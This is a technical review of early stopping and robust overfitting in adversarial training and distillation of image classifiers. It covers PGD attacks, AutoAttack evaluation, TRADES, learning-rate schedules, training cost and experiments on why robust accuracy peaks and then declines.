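# Early stopping in adversarial training and distillation: robust overfitting and shorter training schedules

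## Adversarial training, distillation and the cost of an epoch

Adversarial training makes image classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. During training, an attack alters each image before the classifier learns from it. The method has resisted strong attacks better than most other defences, but it is slow because the attack must run again for every image on every pass through the training data. Robustness on test images often peaks partway through a run and then declines, an effect called robust overfitting, so a shorter run can produce a better model in less time. Researchers use the term "early stopping" loosely for several ways of exploiting this, both in adversarial training itself and in distillation, where one network learns from the outputs of another that is already robust.

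### Attacks within a fixed limit

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, in one of ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network that labelled 95.01% of the test images correctly, but none of them after they attacked the images.

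Experiments limit how much an attacker can change an image, because an attacker with no limit could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a ship, which would not test the classifier's robustness. The image is a list of numbers $x$, one for each red, green and blue value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the perturbation $\delta$ is the list of changes added to them. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value in $\delta$, so every number in $x$ can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and all of them can change at once. That is about 3% of the range, usually too little for a person to notice. The set of permitted images around $x$ is called the $\ell_\infty$ ball. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs at higher resolution, a limit of 4/255 is common. Some experiments limit the Euclidean length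 of $\delta$ (the $\ell_2$ norm) instead.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it still has. For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, training images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the network's answer gets worse, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

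The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats

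$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value of the perturbation moves by the step size $\alpha$. The projection then clips any value outside the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ to the nearest end. With $\alpha = 2/255$, a value that starts at zero and always moves the same way reaches the limit in four steps. In a ten-step attack (PGD-10), the remaining steps adjust values whose best direction changes as the others move.

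After the last attack step, the optimizer updates the weights on the perturbed images as it would on ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, so Mądry and colleagues relied on their experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

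### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. The main CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Because an attack can miss an existing damaging perturbation, each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on the model's real robustness.

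*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains why PGD leaves that bound too high. PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice leaves the loss stuck well below its maximum. With the usual cross-entropy loss, when a network gives the true class a probability very near 1, the gradient becomes so small that it rounds to zero, and the attack stops moving even though damaging perturbations may be nearby. Any single attack also misses some perturbations that other attacks would find.

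Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by ten. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and Square Attack searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any one of them.

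AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences, and the drop was more than ten points for 13 of them. For the model of Mądry and colleagues it was three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is fairly consistent with their conjecture. Gaps of this size are normal for sound adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack on the same network. A PGD figure from one study is therefore not comparable with an AutoAttack figure from another, and a difference of four or five points between them may be due only to the choice of attack.

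AutoAttack is now the usual final evaluation. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field, ranks models by it. But AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch, because an image that withstands every attack can take about 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries, compared with ten iterations for PGD-10. Researchers usually monitor training with PGD and run AutoAttack at the end, and the model that performs best under PGD may not be the best under AutoAttack.

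### TRADES and distillation

Much of the later work starts from a variant of the objective that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced under the name TRADES. They split robust error into two parts: images that the model gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. The loss has a term for each:

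$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term penalizes any difference between the outputs on the clean image and its attacked copy $x'$, regardless of the true class. Raising $1/\lambda$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On a large CIFAR-10 network, raising it from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%.

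Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. Where an ordinary label is just "cat", a teacher may give 70% to cat, 20% to dog and the rest to other classes. These soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other and how sure one can reasonably be. Adversarial distillation uses a robust teacher and attacks the student's inputs during training. It is similar to TRADES, which uses the network's own output on the clean image as the target for the attacked one, but adversarial distillation can use the teacher's probabilities instead. An older defence, also called distillation, does not involve learning from a robust teacher. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists it among the defences that stronger attacks defeated.

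### Epochs and learning-rate schedules

An epoch is one pass through the training set. The network processes the images in batches and updates its weights once per batch. With the common batch size of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. A high rate speeds up early progress but keeps the weights from settling, so most schedules start high and then reduce the rate, which is called learning-rate decay. In the most common schedule for adversarial training, the rate starts at 0.1, falls to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150, and the run ends at epoch 200. In the CIFAR-10 run of Mądry and colleagues, the training loss dropped sharply each time the rate fell. Other schedules lower the rate smoothly along a cosine curve, or raise it first and then lower it in a single cycle.

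Researchers have never agreed much on how long to train. Pang and colleagues found that 21 published methods used between 30 and 300 epochs, and that five of them used 200 epochs with decays at 100 and 150. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still used that schedule for all its models in October 2026. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) used 110 epochs with decays at 100 and 105 in April of the same year. Comparing such studies is risky because their schedules and other settings can differ. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, a difference that few proposed improvements to adversarial training match.

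### What an epoch costs

Each PGD step needs a forward pass, in which the network computes its outputs and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. After $K$ steps the weight update needs one more of each. Shafahi and colleagues accordingly put the cost at roughly $K+1$ times that of ordinary training, so a run of $T$ epochs costs about as much as

$$T \times (K+1)$$

ordinary epochs. For 200 epochs with PGD-10 that is $200 \times 11 = 2{,}200$. On CIFAR-10 it means 78,200 weight updates and about 860,000 forward-backward passes. Every epoch left out saves the equivalent of eleven ordinary ones. TRADES costs slightly more per batch, because its weight update runs both the clean and the attacked images through the network.

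*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives a factor of $K$ for PGD training, leaving out the weight update, but includes the update for single-step training, where it equates one epoch with two ordinary ones. Measured slowdowns are somewhat smaller than $K+1$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418, a factor of 6.9 rather than the predicted 8. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, two-step training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, rather than 3. One likely reason is that an attack step needs the gradient only for the image and can skip part of the computation for the weights. At those ratios the 2,200 would be about 1,750 to 1,900, which does not change the conclusion.

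Those 5,418 minutes are nearly four days, for one network on a small dataset. Two early groups that trained on ImageNet used 53 and 128 graphics processors. Smaller networks and newer equipment have made training on CIFAR-10 much faster. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), 100 epochs of PGD training on ResNet-18, a network of modest size, took 6,954 seconds, just under two hours. A single-step method took 1,902 seconds for the same number of epochs. Single-step training reduces $K$ and shorter training reduces $T$, so the savings multiply when the two are combined.

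### What "early stopping" can mean

Rice and colleagues use "early stopping" to mean checkpoint selection, in which the run goes to its planned end and the researcher keeps the best saved model. Many later authors do the same. Checkpoint selection may produce a better model, but it does not reduce $T$, and evaluating the checkpoints adds computation. Pan and Yao, for example, train for all 100 epochs and keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 images held out of the training set. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch adds about 2% to the training computation. Using the whole CIFAR-10 test set would add nearly a fifth and, as Rice and colleagues warned, would leak test information into the choice of model.

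Early stopping in the older, stricter sense halts the run when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving. A typical rule has a "patience", the number of epochs it allows without improvement. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) trained its adversarial models for up to 75 epochs with a patience of seven, then restored the best checkpoint. However, its rule used clean accuracy, which may not fall when robust accuracy does. If a 200-epoch run with PGD-10 peaks at epoch 105, a patience of seven ends it at epoch 112 and saves 88 epochs, equivalent in compute to nearly 970 epochs of ordinary training. But the rule can also halt a run too early, because robust accuracy can stall for a while at the high learning rate before the first decay. A run that halts at epoch 80 misses the sudden gain that Rice and colleagues observed just after that decay.

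A short schedule avoids that problem by fixing a small number of epochs in advance and timing the learning-rate decays to fit. The TRADES paper gives 100 epochs for CIFAR-10, but Pang and colleagues found that the released code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends at epoch 76. They class this as early stopping, although no measurement triggers it. Their own default is 110 epochs, with decays at 100 and 105. With ten attack steps, that takes as much compute as about 1,210 ordinary epochs, compared with 2,200 for the long schedule. They also select the best checkpoint, so a short schedule can be combined with checkpoint selection.

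The saving from a short schedule is known before the run begins, but the model's robustness is harder to predict from longer runs. A halted run is the first part of a longer one, so a good checkpoint at epoch 105 of 200 is direct evidence that halting there would have worked. Pang and colleagues' 110-epoch schedule is close to a halted run because its learning rate matches that of the 200-epoch schedule until epoch 105. Moving the first decay from epoch 100 to epoch 75 or 30 produces a different run, and finding out how robust the model will be requires training with that schedule.

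"Early stopping" can also mean ending the attack early instead of the training run. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposed stopping PGD on an image soon after the network misclassifies it, so that training uses milder perturbations at first and harder ones as the network improves. This saves backward passes within each epoch, lowering the average $K$ without changing $T$. When Pang and colleagues tried one version on ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52%. Accuracy fell from 53.58% to 52.65% under PGD-10 and about twice as much under AutoAttack, from 48.51% to 46.6%.

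## Learning curves: robust accuracy peaks and then falls

When a network trains on ordinary images, its test accuracy usually keeps rising slowly even after it fits every training image, so the common practice is to train for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that this practice fails for adversarial training. On all four datasets they tested, robust test error reached a low point during training and then rose, even as the network continued to fit the attacked training images better.

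### The CIFAR-10 curve

Their main run repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues on a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a network with ten times as many channels per layer as the standard ResNet design. It used PGD-10 with a limit of 8/255 to attack both the training and the test images, and followed the usual 200-epoch learning-rate schedule.

Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first decay, at epoch 100. Over the last five epochs it averaged 48.6%, a loss of 8.2 points, or 820 of the 10,000 test images. Nearly half of the computation came after the peak and left the model less robust. Clean accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline.

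This fall is too large to be noise, since the standard deviation over the last five epochs was only 0.41 points. The lowest error is slightly optimistic because it was selected from about 200 checkpoints using the test set, but selecting the checkpoint on held-out images instead made a smaller network's result only 0.2 points worse.

The curve is easy to reproduce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same spike in a ResNet-18's robust accuracy after epoch 100, followed by the same drop. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained for only 100 epochs, decaying the learning rate a third and two thirds of the way through. With the standard optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), robust accuracy fell from 45.81% at the best checkpoint to 41.73% at the last.

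### SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Rice and colleagues repeated the measurement on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). The table shows robust test error in percent, with the final figure averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and limit | Best | Final | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
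| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

On CIFAR-100 the rise began after the first decay, as on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it began before any decay, as early as the ninth epoch in the $\ell_2$ run. The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR runs reached only after their first decay. Rice and colleagues suggest that this rate is low enough for robust overfitting to begin.

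The ImageNet rises are the largest in the table but also the hardest to interpret, because Rice and colleagues continued training two models that Engstrom and colleagues had released, eventually at a learning rate of 0.001. The $\ell_2$ model had already had at least 110 epochs. Nobody could find the logs for the $\ell_\infty$ model, so its earlier schedule is unknown. Its robust error was 66.4% when the continued training began, improved to 62.7% and ended at 85.5%.

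These curves are very noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points at the end of the $\ell_\infty$ run, so measuring from the single best checkpoint exaggerates the rise in robust error. Measured from the released model, the rise is 19.1 points instead of 22.8. Clean error also rose, by 13.5 points in one run and 23.1 in the other, so the models got worse in general, not only in robustness. The runs show that further training can ruin a good robust model, but they don't reliably indicate how much an ordinary ImageNet run would lose.

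The paper also gives three different limits for the $\ell_2$ ImageNet run: 76/255, 128/255 and 3. The last is almost certainly correct, because Croce and Hein list the released model with a limit of 3 and a reported robust accuracy of 35.09% (an error of 64.9%), close to the 63.0% error in the table.

### TRADES and claims of progress

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% robust accuracy for TRADES under PGD-20, 9.6 points higher than the model of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers generally saw this gain as a substantial improvement in the training algorithm.

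Rice and colleagues ran the released TRADES code on the 200-epoch schedule. The lowest robust error was 44.1%, close to the published 43.4%, but it had risen to 50.6% by the end of training. They also tried the 100-epoch schedule in the TRADES paper, and its best checkpoint came just after the first learning rate decay. Since the released code stops at that point, the published result probably comes from almost exactly the point of peak robust accuracy.

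They then chose the best checkpoint for plain PGD training too. Its robust error under the attack from the TRADES paper was 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result. Network size doesn't explain the PGD model's lower error, since it had 28 layers and Zhang and colleagues describe the TRADES network as having 34.

Rice and colleagues also compared the two methods under their own implementation of PGD, which is slightly stronger:

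| Training method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 | 5.6 |

The 44.1% in the paper's text is the accuracy of the best TRADES checkpoint under the weaker attack, so the rise of 5.6 points here is a fairer estimate than the 6.5 points implied by the text. PGD training is 1.8 points better at the peak, and TRADES is 0.8 points better at the end. Comparing TRADES at its peak with PGD training at its end makes TRADES appear 6.4 points better. That apparent progress therefore came mostly from stopping training earlier and only slightly from the new loss.

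Rice and colleagues drew the same conclusion about "virtually all" recent improvements to adversarial training, including logit pairing, feature denoising and matrix estimation. They reran only TRADES, so the evidence for the other methods is weaker.

Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of 53.42% for a PGD model from Rice and colleagues, 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for the older PGD model from Mądry and colleagues, with a marginally smaller perturbation limit for TRADES. The large gain over the older model therefore holds under a much stronger attack. It is less certain that early-stopped PGD training equals TRADES. Croce and Hein list 58% as the originally reported accuracy of the PGD model from Rice and colleagues, which matches the result for a network of twice the width that Rice and colleagues also trained. If that is the model they tested, TRADES may still have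 a small lead under AutoAttack at equal size.

Rankings can still reverse depending on whether one compares best or last checkpoints. Yan and colleagues compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out each update across the directions of a weight matrix. With Muon, robust accuracy hardly fell, from 43.86% at the best checkpoint to 43.68% at the last. SGD was 1.95 points better than Muon at the best checkpoint but worse by the same margin at the last.

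### Smoother learning-rate schedules

Because the CIFAR-10 curve turns upwards so soon after a tenfold drop in the learning rate, a gentler reduction might seem to be the cure. Rice and colleagues tested four alternatives on a pre-activation ResNet-18, a smaller network that they used for most of their further experiments:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs;
- a straight line from 0.1 down to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150;
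- a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs;
- a single cycle that rises to 0.2 and returns to zero over 200 epochs.

The curves became smoother, but robust error still began to rise under all four schedules. None got as low as the abrupt schedule's best robust error of 46.7%. The single cycle came closest to avoiding the rise, since its best checkpoint was near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final model worse.

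They also tuned the abrupt schedule. Moving the first decay from epoch 100 to 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave best errors between 46.9% and 47.4%, at most 0.7 points worse than decaying at epoch 100. Lowering the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 improved the best error to 46.0%, while lowering it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%. Starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 gave 51.0%. Robust overfitting followed in every case. Differences of a few tenths between single runs mean little, but a large drop in the rate clearly produces a better peak. The peak also depends surprisingly little on how long the network trains before the drop, which is encouraging for shorter runs.

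### Wider networks and double descent

In ordinary training, larger networks do not always overfit more. As a network grows, its test error first falls, then rises around the size at which the network can barely fit the training set, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, is one reason researchers consider very large networks safe from overfitting. In adversarial training, however, training for too long lowers robust accuracy, although by the same reasoning it should be safe, since longer training also lets a network fit its data more closely.

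Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths. Final robust error showed double descent as width increased, and it kept falling beyond a width factor of about 5. Going from a width factor of 10 to 20, the largest their hardware could run, lowered the best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The gap between best and final error shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0. Stopping at the right time reduced error much more than the extra width did. The narrower network at its best had 5.6 points less error than the wider one at the end of its run.

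Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues instead that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over epochs. If so, robust error should fall again if training runs long enough. The width experiments cannot test this prediction because they vary the size of the network but not the length of training.

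### Regularization, data augmentation and extra images

Rice and colleagues next tried the standard remedies for overfitting on the smaller network. $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ regularization penalize large weights. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 unlabelled images and uses an ordinary classifier to label them. The table gives robust error for the best setting of each method, with the rise recomputed from the other two columns.

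| Method | Best (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint selection on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| $\ell_1$ regularization | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| $\ell_2$ regularization | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 | 5.0 or 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 |

In the first row, "final" means the checkpoint selected using held-out images. The $\ell_2$ row has two versions because the paper's main table and appendix disagree. The main table gives 55.2% as the final error and repeats 55.2 as the rise, which should be 8.8. The appendix gives a final error of 51.4% and a rise of 8.8, which should be 5.0. The final error of 51.4% is more plausible because the paper calls $\ell_2$ the best explicit regularizer, and an error of 55.2% would make it worse than $\ell_1$.

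Of the methods in the table, only the semi-supervised one improves the best error by more than 0.4 points. Cutout and mixup reduce the later loss of robustness but barely improve the peak, so a researcher who keeps the best checkpoint gains almost nothing from them. Very strong weight penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but only because the network fitted the training images so poorly that both errors were high.

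*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports the same pattern for BETA-AT, a reformulation of adversarial training that eliminates robust overfitting. BETA-AT did much better than the usual methods at the last checkpoint but only about as well as they did with early stopping.

Extra images are the exception. The rise of 6.9 points in the semi-supervised row is mostly noise, since the smoothed curve stays fairly flat while individual checkpoints vary by almost ten points. The 40.2% is therefore partly luck. But extra data does help. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation, with 59.53% robust accuracy, also used extra unlabelled images. However, each semi-supervised epoch takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs of adversarial training.

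### Larger and smaller perturbations

The late fall in robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation limit. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with limits of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, using PGD-10 and the standard 200-epoch schedule. The fall was slight at 2/255 and grew with the limit. At 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

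The $\ell_2$ results of Rice and colleagues fit this trend. Their $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255 allows a milder attack than their $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, as the lower error rates show. With the same network, robust error on SVHN rose by 1.2 points under the $\ell_2$ attack and 6.6 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 5.7 and 6.7 points, respectively. So at small limits, stopping early still saves computation but adds little robustness.

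Above 8/255 the trend appears to reverse. Wei and colleagues measured these robust accuracies:

| Limit | Best (%) | Last (%) | Fall (points) | Fall as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

They interpret the smaller falls as a sign that very large perturbations reduce robust overfitting. However, the peaks are lower too, and each model loses about a tenth of its best robust accuracy. The falls may be smaller only because these models had less robustness to lose.

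### Why the curves cannot identify the cause

Both curves show errors under the same attack with the same limit, and the training error keeps falling while the test error rises. Neither a failing optimizer nor a network that had merely learned to defeat a weak attack, as in catastrophic overfitting, would produce this pattern. The network must be learning something about the training images that does not carry over to new ones.

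Average robust accuracy does not show which test images lost or gained robustness. A net loss of 820 images could mean that 820 lost robustness and none gained it, or that 1,200 lost it and 380 gained it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. It identifies a "forgotten" group that withstood the attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last, although the network still classifies the clean versions correctly. The paper attributes the change to memorized noise from the training set, which would leave the main features of each class intact but bring the decision boundary closer to these images. The comparison is better evidence for that effect than for memorized noise as its cause, because it shows which images became vulnerable but not why.

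The cause of robust overfitting is hard to isolate because many things change together after the first learning rate decay. The training loss falls faster, and the network fits individual images more closely. Any quantity that changes at the same time will correlate with the decline in robustness, whether or not it contributes to the decline. Wei and colleagues, for instance, propose that networks stop using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their score for the use of shared features rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Losing these features could cause robust overfitting, but closer fitting of the training images could cause both the feature loss and the overfitting. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes one factor, such as the learning rate or the set of training images,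 and holds the others fixed.

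## Controlled experiments on the cause

The learning rate is the easiest factor to change on its own. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs, with and without learning-rate decay. At a constant rate of 0.1, robust accuracy levelled off on both training and test images and stayed level. Test robust accuracy began to fall soon after they lowered the rate, whichever epoch they chose. They also varied the size of the cut at epoch 100, from none to twentyfold, and larger cuts made robust overfitting worse.

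Leaving out the learning rate decay does not solve robust overfitting, because the decay also produces the gain in robust accuracy just before the drop. The drop can also begin without a decay. In the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, it began at the initial learning rate of 0.01. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reports it on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate, in a 28-layer Wide ResNet with a width factor of 5. Robust test error rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs, as the paper's double-descent account predicts. A medium-sized network overfitted without recovering, and a small one kept improving.

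These results rule out learning rate decay as the only trigger. They are compatible with the weaker rule that robust accuracy falls once a network can fit individual attacked images closely. Lowering the learning rate quickly leads to this close fit, but a large network may reach it without the decay if it trains for long enough.

### Falsely memorized features

Wang and colleagues explain the fall in terms of non-robust features, which are patterns that help identify a class in ordinary images but change under a permitted perturbation. Suppose the attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a training photograph of a dog, and the network labels it a cat. At a high learning rate, the network cannot memorize many such images, so the attack keeps succeeding on part of the training set. After the learning rate decays, the network can draw more intricate decision boundaries and learns to label the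 altered photograph "dog". In doing so, it learns to treat some cat-like patterns as signs of a dog.

That false association helps an attacker at test time. Before the network learned it, the attacker had to add patterns from another class to make the network mistake a new photograph of a cat for a dog. Now some cat-like patterns also work, and they are easier to find when starting from a photograph of a cat.

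To check that the network memorizes these images, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that it misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on the same images. The later network classified most of them correctly with decay, but fewer than 25% without it.

One of four further tests for the harm planted extra non-robust features in the training images, using perturbations of up to 4/255 that lowered the loss instead of raising it. Training then continued for ten epochs from the checkpoint at epoch 100, with random noise of the same size as a control. Stronger planted features led to lower test robust accuracy, but the effect was much weaker if the learning rate stayed high.

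Another experiment attacked test images on successively later checkpoints and used the network from epoch 60 to measure how much the attacked images resembled the wrong class. The resemblance faded as robust overfitting progressed, as expected if the attack no longer needs to add patterns from that class.

The account also predicts that if, for example, the network often mistook dogs in the training set for cats before the decay, it should more often mistake cats in the test set for dogs afterwards. Across all pairs of classes, this correlation rose after the decay and stayed close to zero without it. Errors in the two directions should also become more equal, and the network's confusion matrix did become much more symmetric.

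The class-pair result is the most persuasive, because a general theory of overfitting does not predict that errors would reverse direction. Planting features is closer to a direct intervention, but it also makes the training images easier to classify, which could affect robustness in other ways.

### Stronger attacks and a 500-epoch run

On this account, robust overfitting occurs only when the attack is strong enough to add many non-robust features but weak enough for the network to memorize them. When Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from zero to 20/255, the fall in robust test accuracy grew until about 10/255 and then shrank.

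A better test of the idea strengthened the training attack only after the learning rate decay and kept the evaluation at 8/255. Robust accuracy then fell less. With a training limit of 12/255, a network using a running average of its weights exceeded 57% robust accuracy under PGD-20, but a limit of 16/255 reduced robustness. How far robust accuracy falls therefore depends on the training attack as well as the learning rate.

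Wang and colleagues used these findings to design rebalanced adversarial training (ReBAT). It lowers the learning rate by a smaller factor and adds a loss term that keeps the network's outputs close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own. ReBAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.13% at the checkpoint that did best under PGD-20 and 51.22% after 200 epochs. With plain PGD training, it fell from 47.51% at the best checkpoint to 42.31% at the end. ReBAT's final clean accuracy was 81.91%, lower than the 84.67% from plain PGD training.

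With CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, ReBAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.22% after 200 epochs to 51.32% after 500. Longer training no longer reduced robust accuracy, but it was hardly worth the extra compute. ReBAT without CutMix had already reached 51.22% in 200 epochs, so the 300 extra epochs, which took about as much compute as 3,300 epochs of ordinary training, gained only 0.1 percentage points over that simpler run.

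### Removing training images

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed attacked images from training according to their current loss. Removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, while removing large-loss images from around epoch 100 did not. The two removals started at different times, so the comparison is not exact. They also found that robust overfitting came mainly from images whose loss became small only after the learning-rate decay, and much less from images whose loss had been small all along.

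Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that fitting hard images causes the fall in robust accuracy. They ranked images by their average loss over a whole training run and trained a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random images, with equal numbers from each class. Robust accuracy declined late in training on the random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images it stayed close to chance, even with longer training or a different optimizer.

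The disagreement is largely about when to measure the loss. If an image's loss stays high for 100 epochs and then drops as the network memorizes it, its average loss is high but its current loss is low. Liu and colleagues count that image as hard, while Yu and colleagues count it as a small-loss image. When Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the loss on the easiest tenth of the images fell fastest at first. Later, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest while robust test error rose.

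Removing the hardest images before training does not prevent robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues enlarged the training set in order of difficulty, from the easiest 10,000 images to all 50,000, and found that the extra images helped only with early stopping. Robust overfitting apparently returns before the hardest images are added, which may be why Yu and colleagues still saw it after leaving out large-loss images.

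Discarding images wastes data, so Yu and colleagues kept them all but stopped the network from fitting any of them too closely. On CIFAR-10, their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), takes effect when an image's loss drops below 1.5, where the network still gives the true class a probability of only 22%.

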